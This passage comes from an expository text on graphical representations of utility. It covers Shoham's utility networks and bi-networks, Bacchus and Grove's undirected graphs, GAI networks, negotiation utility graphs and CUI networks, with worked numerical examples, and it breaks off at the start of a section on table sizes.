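The person in the example values only a Rolls-Royce (0.1), a Maserati (0.2) and a Ford (0.7). If we learn that this person gets no pleasure from British cars, the Rolls-Royce drops out and the Ford's share rises to 0.7/(0.2 + 0.7) = 7/9, or about 0.78, although the person likes the Ford no more than before. (Shoham's paper mistakenly prints 7.77.) Getting a Maserati for certain is still exactly as good as a 2/7 chance of the Ford, because 0.2/0.7 and (2/9)/(7/9) both equal 2/7. Conditioning removes some sources of satisfaction without changing the proportions among the others.

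Utility independence also follows the probabilistic definition, so x is independent of y when u(x | y) = u(x). The Ford is not independent of the non-British cars, because its utility given those cars is 7/9, while its unconditional utility is 0.7. Shoham adds a Toyota to get a case where independence holds. It holds, for example, if the Rolls-Royce and the Ford have weights of 1/3 each and the Maserati and the Toyota have 1/6 each. The cars from English-speaking countries (the Rolls-Royce and the Ford) then account for 2/3 of the person's total utility and also 2/3 of the utility from European cars, since the Rolls-Royce has twice the weight of the Maserati. Unlike classical utility independence, this relation is always symmetric.

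### Overlap is not the same as having both

The symbol ∩ can mislead here. For events, x ∩ y means that both x and y happen. For sets of factors, it means the satisfaction that x and y have in common, while someone who has both x and y gets everything in either set. Owning all the cars from English-speaking countries and all the European ones gives this person 5/6 of the total satisfaction, but the overlap, the Rolls-Royce, gives 1/3.

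Shoham's definition of independence differs from additive independence. In the additive version of the health and wealth table, health and wealth are additively independent. But as factors they have nothing in common, so u(health | wealth) is 0, and by Shoham's definition they are as dependent as they could be, just as mutually exclusive events are dependent in probability.

In *Expected Utility Networks*, La Mura and Shoham describe the 1997 notion differently. They say two yes-or-no attributes are independent in Shoham's sense if each contributes its own fixed amount to a sum, and they count health and wealth in the additive table as independent. But this is the condition for treating health and wealth as factors in the first place. A network's missing arrows would have to represent a different condition, u(x | y) = u(x).

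### From motives to what serves them

Shoham gives utilities the same arithmetic as probabilities, so he could have used Bayesian networks for them without further comment. He worries that this would be little more than a formal exercise. People can build and understand a Bayesian network because they already have a grasp of what causes what, and it is hard to imagine anyone drawing the burglar alarm network without it. They need something that plays the same role to build and understand a utility network.

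Shoham's arrows represent teleology, which he describes as "a form of 'mental causality'". For example, an arrow runs from art to visiting the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art because the value someone places on art determines, at least in part, the value they place on the visit. They want to visit to the extent that doing so satisfies their desire for art.

Shoham's larger example is a person with two basic motives, a love of art and a love of a particular BMW motorcycle. The arrows are:

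- love of motorcycles → owning the motorcycle
- love of motorcycles → reading *Dirt Bike* magazine
- love of art → visiting the museum
- love of art → owning an original de Kooning
- owning the motorcycle → money
- owning the de Kooning → money

With seven yes-or-no nodes, a full table of shares would need 127 numbers, and the network needs 14.

Shoham mentions one independence that the graph implies. Given that the person wishes to buy the motorcycle, the utility of money is independent of the love of motorcycles. Some of the satisfaction of owning the motorcycle might come from having a cheap way to get to work rather than from loving motorcycles. Money helps to buy the motorcycle either way, so money's share of the satisfaction of ownership doesn't depend on where that satisfaction comes from. Owning the motorcycle therefore screens off money from the love of motorcycles, as the alarm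 screens off John's call from the burglary.

A reader could take the arrow from art to the museum as any of three causal claims:

- Satisfying the desire to visit the museum helps to satisfy the desire for art.
- The desire for art causes a desire to visit the museum.
- The desire for art causes the person to actually visit the museum.

Shoham accepts the two claims about desires but rejects the claim about behavior. His networks represent a person's state of mind. Someone who loves art may never get to the museum for reasons unrelated to their preferences, and even the most intense interest in the motorcycle doesn't guarantee that a person will buy one.

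### A worked example

Shoham gives no numbers for this network, so the following ones are invented. Keep only the nodes for art and the museum visit, and let

- u(Art) = 0.4
- u(visit | Art) = 0.5
- u(visit | not Art) = 0.1

Then u(visit) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. By Bayes' rule, u(Art | visit) = 0.2/0.26, or about 0.77. The person's total satisfaction divides up like this:

| | From a museum visit | Not from a museum visit |
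|---|---|---|
| **Through art** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Not through art** | 0.06 | 0.54 |

Art accounts for 40% of everything that could satisfy this person, and museum visits can provide half of the satisfaction from art. A visit also provides a tenth of the satisfaction unrelated to art, perhaps because the museum has a good café. The 0.77 means that about three quarters of a visit's value comes from art.

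The 0.26 means that the person would be indifferent between a guaranteed museum visit, with nothing else they value, and a 26% chance of having everything they value. None of these numbers is the probability of an event, so 0.26 is not the chance that the person goes to the museum, and 0.77 is not the chance that someone we meet there loves art.

The same shares would fit an arrow from the visit to art, with u(visit) = 0.26, u(Art | visit) = 0.77 and u(Art | not visit) = 0.27. As with fire and smoke, the numbers alone don't determine the arrow's direction, which also depends on the claim that the person values the museum for the sake of art.

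The missing arrow between the museum and the de Kooning means that the two are independent given art. If each provides half of the satisfaction this person gets from art, then a quarter of that satisfaction must be available from either one. Having both therefore provides three quarters of it (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4). The museum leaves half of the desire for art unsatisfied, and the painting then satisfies half of what is left. This is a multiplicative utility function, and it makes the museum and the painting partial substitutes.

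### Difficulties

The missing arrow between the two basic motives is harder to defend. In a Bayesian network, two nodes that have no parents and no arrow between them are independent. If art accounts for 40% of the person's satisfaction and motorcycles for 50%, independence requires that exactly 20% belong to both. But a love of art and a love of motorcycles sound like separate sources of satisfaction, and separate sets are never independent unless one of them contributes nothing. An arrow from one motive to the other would allow them to be separate. It would also open a path from the love of motorcycles through art and the de Kooning to money, so we would have to fix ownership of both the motorcycle and the painting to make money independent of the love of motorcycles.

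Another difficulty is that shares can't be negative. A vegetarian may find beef repellent, but u(beef | vegetarian) can't go below 0. The network can instead assign utility to the absence of a bad thing, but this is awkward for things that serve one motive and frustrate another. Suppose owning the motorcycle brings pleasure worth 0.3 and takes away peace of mind worth 0.2. The node for owning it would have a utility of 0.3, and the lost 0.2 would appear under another node, such as "staying off motorcycles". No single node would show that owning the motorcycle is worth 0.1 on balance.

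Interactions between goods can require extra factors. The textbook section *9.1 Preferences and Utility* uses holiday outings as an example. Two outings on the same day are substitutes for someone who would enjoy one but not two. If the outings are close together but far from home, they may be complements, because two outings can justify a long journey that one wouldn't. A simple additive function can't represent either case. Shoham's factors can represent substitutes by overlapping, so that either outing provides the same factor. Complements need a bonus factor, like the one for being both healthy and wealthy. If each outing alone is worth 0.1 and the pair is worth 1, the bonus factor has a weight of 0.8. The network needs a separate node for doing both, and that node holds most of the person's utility.

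The shares also depend on what else the model includes. In the four-car example, cars from English-speaking countries were independent of European cars. If we add a sailing boat that the person values as much as all four cars together, every car's share falls by half, so the cars from English-speaking countries account for 1/3 of the total. Their share of the utility from European cars is still 2/3, so the independence is lost, although the person would make all the same choices among cars. Probability doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because the probabilities of all the possibilities must sum to 1 whether or not the model describes them in detail. The total in a utility distribution depends on what the analyst includes. The independence still holds conditionally, within the satisfaction that comes from cars, so adding a node for "cars" would repair the network.

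The choice of zero matters for a similar reason. In the additive table, health alone has 2/3 of the utility of having both goods. Adding 1 to every entry changes no preference, but it changes the ratio to 3/4. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proves that this is a general problem for ratios. It assumes that the conditional utility of x given y is a smooth enough function of only u(x, y) and u(y), and that it increases with u(x, y). If it also doesn't depend on the choice of zero and scales with the unit, it must be proportional to u(x, y) − u(y). Here u(x, y) is the utility of having x and y together, while Shoham's numerator is the utility of their overlap. His ratio also relies on a third number, the utility of having no factors at all, which he sets to 0. His shares are therefore meaningful as ratios of differences from that point, but only to the extent that the idea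 of a person who has nothing they value is meaningful.

It is also unclear what evidence would support an arrow. Additive independence, which Bacchus and Grove test with their two lotteries, justifies the weights of yes-or-no attributes but not the links. We could test the claim about the museum and the painting by asking whether having both is as good as a three-quarters chance of complete artistic satisfaction. The claim about money is much harder to test, because nobody can offer "love of motorcycles" as a lottery prize. Shoham gives no general condition on preferences under which the network's independences hold.

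Factors may also be unintuitive. Shoham advises thinking about sets of factors instead, which helps with a question such as how much of a museum visit's appeal comes from art. It helps less with the 0.1 in the example, which requires the person to estimate what share of all their non-artistic satisfaction a museum visit could provide.

### Bi-networks

A utility network contains no probabilities, so it can't be used alone to choose between actions with uncertain results. Shoham proposes joining it to a Bayesian network through undirected links between their nodes. The combined network, called a bi-network, is the graphical version of his bi-distribution. The links induce utilities on the Bayesian network and probabilities on the utility network.

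In the simple version, we do the calculations in each network separately and use the links only to compute expected utilities, much as we use the value nodes of an influence diagram. Suppose the person in the example has a 30% chance of visiting the museum. If nothing else would provide the same satisfaction, the visit contributes 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.078 to expected utility. News of free admission might raise the chance to 50% and the contribution to 0.13, without changing the utility network. If we learned instead that the person gets nothing from art, we would condition the utility network and leave the 30% unchanged. The visit's utility would become 0.1, but as a share of a smaller total, so we couldn't compare it directly with 0.26.

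This separation is hard to maintain. People who love art are more likely to visit museums, so learning about someone's tastes should often change our predictions about them. Beliefs affect utilities too. La Mura and Shoham point out that the value of catching a particular cab depends on how likely it is to rain and whether another cab will come along. Something valuable only as a means gets its value from making something else more likely. Money in the motorcycle network seems to be valuable in this way. If the person found out that nobody was selling the motorcycle, they would value money less, although they would love motorcycles as much as before. The 1997 network can represent this belief only within the conditional utilities.

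Shoham mentions a more ambitious bi-network that might handle such cases. Its two halves would share nodes, and it would allow probabilities to be conditioned on utilities and vice versa. He left it for future work and gave no rules for the conditioning. By 1999, he and La Mura suspected that additive notions of utility independence, including his own, were part of why expected utility had been so hard to break into pieces. They proposed a multiplicative notion instead.

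## What does a missing link mean in an undirected utility graph?

The graphs of Bacchus and Grove are two years older than Shoham's networks, and their links have no arrowheads. Each node stands for one attribute. A missing link between two attributes means that the person doesn't care how the two are correlated when all the other attributes are held fixed. A link means that the person does care, for at least some values of the others. This reading requires only preferences between lotteries, not motives or shares of satisfaction.

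### Holding the other attributes fixed

Two attributes may fail to be additively independent only because both interact with a third. To allow for this, divide the attributes into three groups, X, Y and Z, with none left over. X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z if, whatever fixed value Z takes, only the separate probabilities of X and Y matter to the person. This holds exactly when the utility function has the form

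u = f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y).

Z can interact with either of the other groups, but no term contains attributes from both X and Y.

Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz (2007), in *Réseaux GAI pour la prise de décision*, describe a diner who chooses a main course, a wine and a dessert. The diner mostly wants the wine to suit the main course, but also prefers ice cream after steak and cake after fish. The utility of a menu is the sum of one number for the wine and one for the dessert, both of which depend on the main course:

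| | Red wine | White wine | Cake | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steak** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Fish** | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Steak with red wine and ice cream is therefore worth 7. We can test for a link between wine and dessert by fixing the main course as steak and comparing two coin-toss lotteries. In the first, the diner gets either red wine with ice cream or white wine with cake, which averages (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5. In the second, the diner gets either red wine with cake or white wine with ice cream, which averages (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5. With fish, both lotteries average 2.5. The diner is indifferent between the two lotteries whichever main course is fixed, so wine and dessert have no link, and the graph is a chain from wine to main course to dessert.

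An equivalent test compares gains in utility. Two attributes have no link if the gain from changing one is the same at every value of the other, with the rest held fixed. Switching from white wine to red gains 4 with steak, whatever the dessert, but loses 4 with fish, so wine and main course need a link. Health and wealth need a link in the original table for the same reason. Choosing a different zero or unit never adds or removes a link, because it multiplies all the gains by the same factor. Shoham's independences, by contrast, depend on the choice of zero.

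A link is the same plain line whatever kind of interaction it stands for. Wealth makes health more valuable without changing which level of health is better, while changing the main course reverses the ranking of the wines. In *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*, Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) observe that researchers in artificial intelligence want to represent such reversals. Grabisch and Labreuche themselves assume that the ranking of an attribute's values never depends on the other attributes, which they think is true of most decision problems.

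### Why the graph is always exact

Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has an undirected graph that matches its conditional additive independences exactly. In this graph, Z separates X from Y (every path between them passes through Z) if and only if X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z.

Links between pairs of attributes can capture facts about whole groups, and the reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no attributes. We can write any utility function of such attributes as a sum of products. The original table, for example, is 0.4h + 0.2w + 0.4hw. Each function has only one such sum, and two attributes have a link exactly when some product in it contains both. If Z separates X from Y, no product contains members of both X and Y, since a link would then join them directly. Every product therefore involves only X and Z or only Z and Y, so the function has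 the form f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y). Conversely, if the function has that form, no product contains members of both X and Y, so no link joins them and Z separates them. The same argument works for attributes with more values, with tables in place of products.

Bacchus and Grove's own proof relies on a result by Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz, who showed that an independence relation has an exact undirected graph if and only if it meets five conditions. In each of these, "independent" means independent given Z:

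| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If X is independent of Y, then Y is independent of X. |
| Decomposition | If X is independent of Y and W together, it is independent of each separately. |
| Intersection | If X is independent of Y once W is fixed, and of W once Y is fixed, it is independent of Y and W together. |
| Strong union | Fixing more attributes never destroys an independence. |
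| Transitivity | If X and Y are independent, any other single attribute is independent of at least one of them. |

Some of these conditions leave attributes unmentioned, which the original definition doesn't allow. Bacchus and Grove therefore extend it, so that X and Y count as independent given Z if we can divide the leftover attributes between X and Y and get an independence in the original sense. This makes transitivity easy to prove, because any leftover attribute ends up on one side and is then independent of the other. Intersection is harder to prove because it requires a lemma that if we can write a utility function without one interaction, and also without another, we can write it without both at once. For yes-or-no attributes, this follows because there is only one way to write a utility function as a sum of products.

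A second theorem gives the formula for the utility function. A clique is a set of attributes that are all linked to one another, and it is maximal if no other attribute could join it. Separation in a graph correctly implies independence if and only if the utility function is a sum of terms, one for each maximal clique. This is because attributes that occur together in a product are all linked to one another, so some clique contains them all. The menu graph has two maximal cliques, wine with main course and dessert with main course, which correspond to the two halves of the table.

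The savings grow with the number of attributes. Suppose someone is choosing fish or meat for dinner on each of ten evenings. They dislike eating the same thing two evenings running, but don't mind repeats further apart. The graph is a chain of ten nodes, and its maximal cliques are the nine pairs of consecutive evenings. Nine tables with four entries each hold 36 numbers, whereas a single table of all the outcomes would hold 1,024. Even 36 is more than necessary, because the tables overlap, and the value of having fish on the second evening could go in either of two tables. The sum of products has one constant, ten single terms and nine pairs, which makes 20 numbers. After we choose the zero and the unit, that leaves 18 to assess instead of 1,022.

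The chain's missing links are substantive assumptions about the person's preferences. For example, they imply that once the fifth dinner is fixed, the person doesn't care how the first four dinners are correlated with the last five. To represent someone who gets tired of fish only on the third evening in a row, the graph would also need links between evenings two days apart.

### The contrast with probability

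An undirected graph can't always represent probabilistic independence exactly. In the burglar alarm network, burglaries and earthquakes are independent until you find out that the alarm is ringing, so strong union fails. Transitivity also fails, because the alarm depends on both. An undirected graph needs a link between burglary and earthquake to allow for their dependence once you know about the alarm, but then it no longer shows that they are otherwise independent. Conditional additive independence doesn't have this problem, because fixing an attribute never makes two others interact.

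Bacchus and Grove admit that the contrast is a bit misleading, because conditional additive independence is a fairly weak concept that applies only when the rest of the outcome is held fixed. Burglary and earthquake are independent when we average over whether the alarm rings, but utilities have no comparable operation. If we considered only independences in which all the other variables are known, an undirected graph would also capture them exactly for any probability distribution without zeros.

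### Three pairs or one triple?

The graph can also hide structure. Bacchus and Grove's example is the function

u(x, y, z) = f(x, y) + f(y, z) + f(x, z),

where the three f's may be different functions. Think of a host who is deciding which of three friends to invite and enjoys seeing each pair of them together. Every pair interacts, so the graph is a triangle. Its only maximal clique contains all three friends, and the theorem then allows any function of the three attributes. The graph would be the same if the host got an extra benefit only when all three friends came.

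With 20 potential guests, the host's utility function is specified by 211 numbers: one constant, 20 single terms and 190 pairwise terms. But every guest is linked to every other, so the graph corresponds to a single table with 1,048,576 entries.

Generalized additive independence (GAI) solves this because its definition specifies the groups of attributes directly. The groups may overlap, but together they must include every attribute. They are generalized additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that have the same joint probabilities for the attributes within each group.

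We can test this on the host, supposing each pair of friends who come together is worth 1. In the first lottery, there is a 1/4 chance that nobody comes and a 1/4 chance that each of the three pairs comes. In the second, there is a 1/4 chance that all three friends come and a 1/4 chance that each comes alone. For any two friends, both lotteries give a 1/4 chance that both come, a 1/4 chance that neither does, and a 1/4 chance for each of them to come without the other. The expected utility is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4 in the first lottery and (3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3/4 in the second. If having all three together were worth an extra 1, the second lottery's expected utility would rise to 1 and the host would prefer it. The three pairs would then no longer be generalized additively independent.

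Groups of attributes have this property exactly when utility is a sum of one term for each group. Such a sum is sufficient because the expected value of each term depends only on the probabilities within its group. To prove the converse, Bacchus and Grove treat each group as one large variable and apply a theorem by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. His theorem covers cases where some combinations of values are impossible, which happens when groups overlap because a shared attribute must have the same value in each group.

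Bacchus and Grove had not seen the condition defined explicitly before. Braziunas and Boutilier, in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2005), credit Fishburn with introducing the model, and Grabisch and Labreuche trace it to his 1967 work. Bacchus and Grove doubt that analysts could find the right groups by testing the condition directly, so they expect the simpler tests on pairs to remain important.

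GAI places no limits on the interactions within a group. Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, describe someone who likes lamb and a vegetable dish equally with white wine, but prefers the lamb when the wine is red. No multilinear function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the two dishes the same score, making them equal with red wine too. A GAI function can represent them by including a table with a utility for each combination of dish and wine.

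### Networks with groups as nodes

Gonzales and Perny turn a GAI function into a graph by making each group a node. Their main example, which they develop in *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, has eight attributes, A to H, and the utility function

u₁(a, b) + u₂(c, e) + u₃(b, c, d) + u₄(b, d, f) + u₅(b, g) + u₆(h).

The nodes are AB, CE, BCD, BDF, BG and H. Only nodes with attributes in common can have a link, and the label on the link, called a separator, lists those attributes. The links in the example are:

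- AB to BCD, with separator B
- CE to BCD, with separator C
- BCD to BDF, with separator BD
- BDF to BG, with separator B

A missing link here means something different from one in Bacchus and Grove's graphs. AB and BG both contain B but have no link. The rule requires only a path between them on which every node contains B, such as the one through BCD and BDF. As Gonzales and colleagues explain, the links only mark shared attributes, and they have no direction because sharing is symmetric. The claims about preferences come from the choice of groups. For example, A appears in only one group, with B, so fixing B makes A additively independent of everything else.

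The calculations are simplest when the network is a tree, or several separate trees as in this example, but building a tree sometimes requires larger groups. Suppose four attributes interact in a ring, with terms for the pairs 12, 23, 34 and 41. Gonzales and Perny replace these four groups with two, 123 and 134, using triangulation, a standard method for Bayesian networks. The new groups can represent the same function, but they no longer show that 1 and 3 don't interact, because both groups contain that pair. For the three friends, the only tree is a single node containing all three. GAI can describe that function more precisely than the triangle does, but the advantage disappears when we build a tree.

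### Finding the best outcome

The diner example shows how a tree helps, this time with cake after fish worth 5 instead of 1. Once the main course is fixed, we can choose the wine and dessert separately. Steak goes best with red wine and ice cream, for a total of 6 + 1 = 7. Fish goes best with white wine and cake, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9, so the best menu is the one with fish. Adding the highest value for wine to the highest value for dessert would give 6 + 5 = 11, but no menu has that total because the 6 requires steak and the 5 requires fish.

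In Gonzales and Perny's example, six tables with 37 entries in total determine the utilities of 1,440 outcomes. To find the best outcome, we work inward from the outer nodes. At AB, we find the best value of A for each value of B and pass its utility to BCD. We do the same at CE for each value of C. We add the results from BG to BDF's table and pass the best total for each combination of B and D to BCD. This gives a total for each of the eight combinations of B, C and D, and the highest is 34. H doesn't interact with anything, so we add its highest value, 10, and get 44. Tracing the choices back outward gives the values of the other attributes. Taking the highest entry in each table separately would give 49, which no outcome achieves.

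In 2007, Gonzales and colleagues timed this method on random problems, using a 2.4 GHz PC. With 40 yes-or-no attributes and five terms of four attributes each, it found the best outcome in 8 milliseconds on average, while the constraint solver Toolbar took about six seconds. Toolbar was faster on problems with ten attributes of ten values each, taking 60 milliseconds while the GAI method took 625.

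The same experiments included problems in which some combinations of values were impossible. Gonzales and colleagues handle these by adding terms that are 0 for possible combinations and minus infinity for impossible ones. On the problems with ten-valued attributes, this raised the GAI program's average time to almost eight seconds, because the extra terms created larger groups. These terms also change what the network represents. Two attributes can end up in the same group because a restaurant doesn't offer some combinations of their values, even if the diner's preferences for them don't interact.

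The cost of large groups is clearest in an experiment from 2009 by Dubus, Gonzales and Perny, in *Multiobjective Optimization using GAI Models*. They created problems with 17 attributes of five values each, which makes about 763 billion outcomes, and two utility functions to satisfy at once. The program had to find all the Pareto-optimal results, meaning those where neither utility could increase without a decrease in the other. The utility functions were chains of pairs, but Dubus and colleagues repeatedly merged neighbouring groups and ran the program again:

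| Attributes in each group | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.141 |
| 5 | 1.486 |
| 9 | 896 |
| 17 | more than 3,600 |

The preferences were the same in every row, so the difference in speed came entirely from how much of their structure the network kept.

### Expected utility from a join tree

When outcomes are uncertain, we need the expected utility of each action. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so we can calculate each term separately, using only the probabilities of the attributes in it. The multiplicative form doesn't generally have this advantage, even though it needs few numbers, because the expectation of a product isn't usually the product of the expectations.

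A common way to calculate probabilities in a Bayesian network is to convert it into a join tree, whose nodes are groups of variables, and find the joint probabilities within each group. Bacchus and Grove point out that if each utility term's attributes all lie within a single node of the join tree, finding the expected utility takes little extra computation.

The alarm network has a join tree with three nodes. The first contains burglary, earthquake and alarm, the second contains alarm and John's call, and the third contains alarm and Mary's call. Suppose you lose 10,000 if there is a burglary without an alarm, and 10 in wasted time if John calls without an alarm. The first loss depends on burglary and alarm, which are both in the first node, and their joint probabilities give a 0.00006 chance of a burglary without an alarm. The second node gives a probability of about 0.05 that John calls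 without an alarm. The expected loss is therefore about 0.60 from burglaries without an alarm plus 0.50 from John's calls without one, or 1.10 in total.

Now suppose that you also find it annoying when both neighbours call. This adds a utility term that involves both John's call and Mary's call, and no node contains both. Their separate probabilities aren't enough, because multiplying them gives about 0.0006, while the probability that both call is about 0.0021. We would have to enlarge a node to include alarm and both calls. In general, the more closely the utility graph resembles the probability network, the less extra work is needed. But the two graphs represent different things, so the variables a person cares about in combination may not be close together in the probability network.

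### Utility graphs in negotiation

Researchers on automated negotiation use similar graphs to work out which goods to trade. *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs* (Robu, Somefun and La Poutré, 2005) considers a program that sells bundles of items to a buyer. Each node is an item the buyer may buy. A link between two items means that having both is worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. The paper's example marks links between complements with a plus sign and links between substitutes with a minus sign, so its links show more than those of Bacchus and Grove.

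Suppose the buyer values item 1 at $7 and item 2 at $5, but having both reduces the total by $5. Items 3 and 4 are worth nothing alone, but each adds $4 if the buyer also has item 2. Each item costs the seller $2. The aim is to maximize the gains from trade (the buyer's value minus the seller's cost), because the price can then divide those gains between buyer and seller. Robu and colleagues choose items 2, 3 and 4, with gains of 13 − 6 = $7. Adding item 1 makes no difference, because its extra value of 7 − 5 = $2 equals its cost.

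Items 1 and 3 have no link, but whether item 3 is available can still affect whether to include item 1. If items 3 and 4 were out of stock, the best bundle would be item 1 alone, with gains of $5. With them in stock, leaving out item 1 is just as good as including it. A missing link means that two items don't interact directly in the buyer's utility function, but we may still have to choose them together.

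The seller's program begins with a graph of all the links that any buyer might have, and adjusts its estimates of the buyer's values after each counter-offer. To find a good bundle, it cuts the graph into parts that share only one or two items, then finds the best choice within each part for every combination of the shared items. In 2,400 simulated negotiations over 50 items, Robu and colleagues found that the program achieved about 97% of the possible gains, even when interactions were strong. It also needed relatively few rounds, whereas an earlier method that assumed no knowledge of the links took about 2,000. But the buyers' interactions always fell within the seller's initial graph, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when that graph omits a real link. *Learning the structure of utility graphs used in multi-issue negotiation* (Robu and La Poutré, 2009) later proposed building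 the graph from past negotiations.

Later work uses hypergraphs, in which one link can join any number of nodes. These can distinguish the host who enjoys three pairs of friends from one who enjoys only the full group of three. In Hadfi and Ito's *Addressing Complexity in Multi-Issue Negotiation via Utility Hypergraphs* (2014), the links stand for constraints on several issues at once. Their *Low-complexity exploration in utility hypergraphs* explains that utility is a sum over the constraints, even though it may depend on the issues in complicated ways. They search the hypergraph by passing messages along its links, and report better results than earlier sampling methods.

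For Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, a link between k issues stands for a bonus or penalty that applies only when the agreement includes all k. Their experiments use only links between pairs, however. A mediator who knows the graph looks for the agreement with the highest total utility, again by cutting the graph into parts. The following averages are for graphs with 50 yes-or-no issues and 50 links:

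| Type of graph | Utility evaluations | Shared issues |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few issues have most of the links) | 60,669 | 2–4 |
| Small-world (most links join near neighbours) | 142,336 | 4–5 |
| Random | 806,912 | 8–10 |

Trying every agreement would take about 10¹⁵ evaluations, so the graph greatly reduces the work. How much it does so depends on the arrangement of the links as well as their number. But if each evaluation is a question to the negotiators, even 60,669 is far more than necessary. A mediator who knows the graph could ask each side for the value of agreeing to nothing, to each issue alone and to each linked pair. These 101 answers determine the whole utility function, so a computer can then do the evaluations.

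Robu and Klein also suggest that much larger negotiations may be manageable. They ran complete searches with up to 200 issues and estimated the effort for up to 2,000. When they split scale-free graphs of 10,000 issues into parts, the parts shared only 2.5% of the issues, or 250. But a method that tries every combination of those 250 issues would need at least 2²⁵⁰ steps. Gonzales and Perny's method avoids this by dealing with one separator at a time. Robu and Klein's graphs have as many links as issues. A connected graph of that kind contains exactly one cycle, so a tree for it never needs more than three issues in a group.

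## What do arrows mean when they record utility independence?

The links in Bacchus and Grove's graphs need no arrowheads because additive independence holds in both directions or in neither. Utility independence is more general (the paper that introduced it, *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, derives the additive form as a special case), and it can hold in only one direction, as it did for the person who found wealth a burden in illness. The next person finds it a burden in health:

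| | Wealthy | Not wealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Healthy** | 3 | 4 |
| **Not healthy** | 1 | 0 |

Health is better for this person with wealth (3 against 1) and without it (4 against 0), so health is utility independent of wealth. Wealth is better in illness (1 against 0) but worse in health (3 against 4), so wealth is not utility independent of health. With h and w equal to 1 for healthy and wealthy, we can write the table in two ways:

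u = w + (4 − 2w)h = 4h + (1 − 2h)w.

Wealth reduces the value of health from 4 to 2, which is still positive, but health changes the value of wealth from 1 to −1. A plain line between the two would show that they interact, but not which one can reverse preferences over the other. Arrows could show this, but the two main proposals use them differently.

### CUI networks

Engel and Wellman (2008), in *CUI Networks*, build a graph from conditional utility independence, or CUI. Divide all the attributes into three groups, X, Y and Z. Y is conditionally utility independent of X given Z if, for every fixed value of Z, preferences over lotteries on Y are the same at every value of X. The utility function then has the form

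U(X, Y, Z) = f(X, Z) + g(X, Z) × U(X⁰, Y, Z), with g always positive,

where X⁰ is any reference value of X. Once we know the utilities at X⁰, every other value of X only shifts and stretches them, by amounts that may depend on Z.

Their example adds a third attribute, location, to health and wealth:

| | City, fit | City, good health | City, sick | Country, fit | Country, good health | Country, sick |
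|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rich** | 12 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| **Medium income** | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Poor** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each country column is a rescaled version of the city column for the same state of health. For a fit person we multiply by 2/3 and add 2, for someone in good health we multiply by 3/4, and for someone sick we subtract 1. Wealth is therefore utility independent of location given health. Location is not utility independent of wealth, because a fit person prefers the city when rich (12 to 10) and the country when poor (4 to 3). (The paper's text says that poor people prefer the country unless they are sick, but in the table a poor person in good health prefers the city.)

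Generalized additive independence (GAI) doesn't reduce the number of entries here. Going from poor to rich raises the city's advantage by 3 for a fit person (from −1 to 2) but by only 1.5 for someone in good health (from 0.5 to 2). All three attributes therefore interact, and a GAI function needs one table with all 18 entries. CUI requires only the nine city utilities and a multiplier and constant for each state of health, or 15 numbers in total.

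A CUI network is a directed acyclic graph that collects such conditions. If S is the set of all attributes, every attribute x must satisfy

CUI(S \ ({x} ∪ Pa(x) ∪ Dn(x)), x | Pa(x) ∪ Dn(x)),

where Pa(x) are the parents of x and Dn(x) its descendants. In words, all the remaining attributes, taken together, are utility independent of x once we fix the parents and descendants of x. The condition doesn't say that x is independent of them. It also fixes the descendants, whereas the corresponding rule for Bayesian networks fixes only the parents.

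The location example gives the chain wealth → health → location. Location has one parent, health, and no descendants, so the graph implies that wealth is utility independent of location given health. It doesn't imply the reverse, because location is a descendant of wealth. The graph implies that two unlinked attributes are independent of each other only if neither is a descendant of the other.

An arrow by itself records neither independence nor dependence. If health and wealth are the only attributes, an arrow between them in either direction leaves no other attributes for the condition to apply to. A CUI network therefore can't record the one-way independence in the opening table, even though that table is the simplest example of it.

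To build a network, Engel and Wellman go through the attributes in some order. For each attribute x, they find a set of attributes to hold fixed so that the rest are independent of x. Any members of this set that are already descendants of x need no new arrow, and the others become parents of x. The graph depends on the order chosen. Taking location, then health, then wealth produces the chain, but taking location, then wealth, then health links all three, which hides the independence.

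### What the nodes store

The formula for the whole utility function comes from applying the CUI condition repeatedly, starting at a node with no children. Number the attributes so that children come before their parents. The first step writes U as f₁ + g₁ × U(the other attributes, with attribute 1 at its reference value). The second step does the same to the utility function that remains, and so on, until

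U = f₁ + g₁f₂ + g₁g₂f₃ + … + g₁g₂…gₙc,

where c is the utility of the outcome with every attribute at its reference value. By the time we reach a node, we have already fixed all its descendants, so its f and g depend only on the node and its parents. Each node stores these two functions.

We can calculate them from ordinary utilities. Pick two settings of the remaining attributes, Y¹ and Y², between which the person is not indifferent. For each value of x and its parents Z,

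g = [U(x, Y², Z) − U(x, Y¹, Z)] / [U(x⁰, Y², Z) − U(x⁰, Y¹, Z)],

f = U(x, Y¹, Z) − g × U(x⁰, Y¹, Z).

For a fit person in the country, with "poor" and "rich" as the two settings, g is (10 − 4)/(12 − 3) = 2/3 and f is 4 − (2/3 × 3) = 2. The value of g means that becoming rich is worth two thirds as much in the country as in the city. If g were above 1, becoming rich would be worth more in the country, and if g were 1 everywhere, there would be additive independence. So g measures the size of the interaction, while Bacchus and Grove's links show only that there is one.

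### How large the tables become

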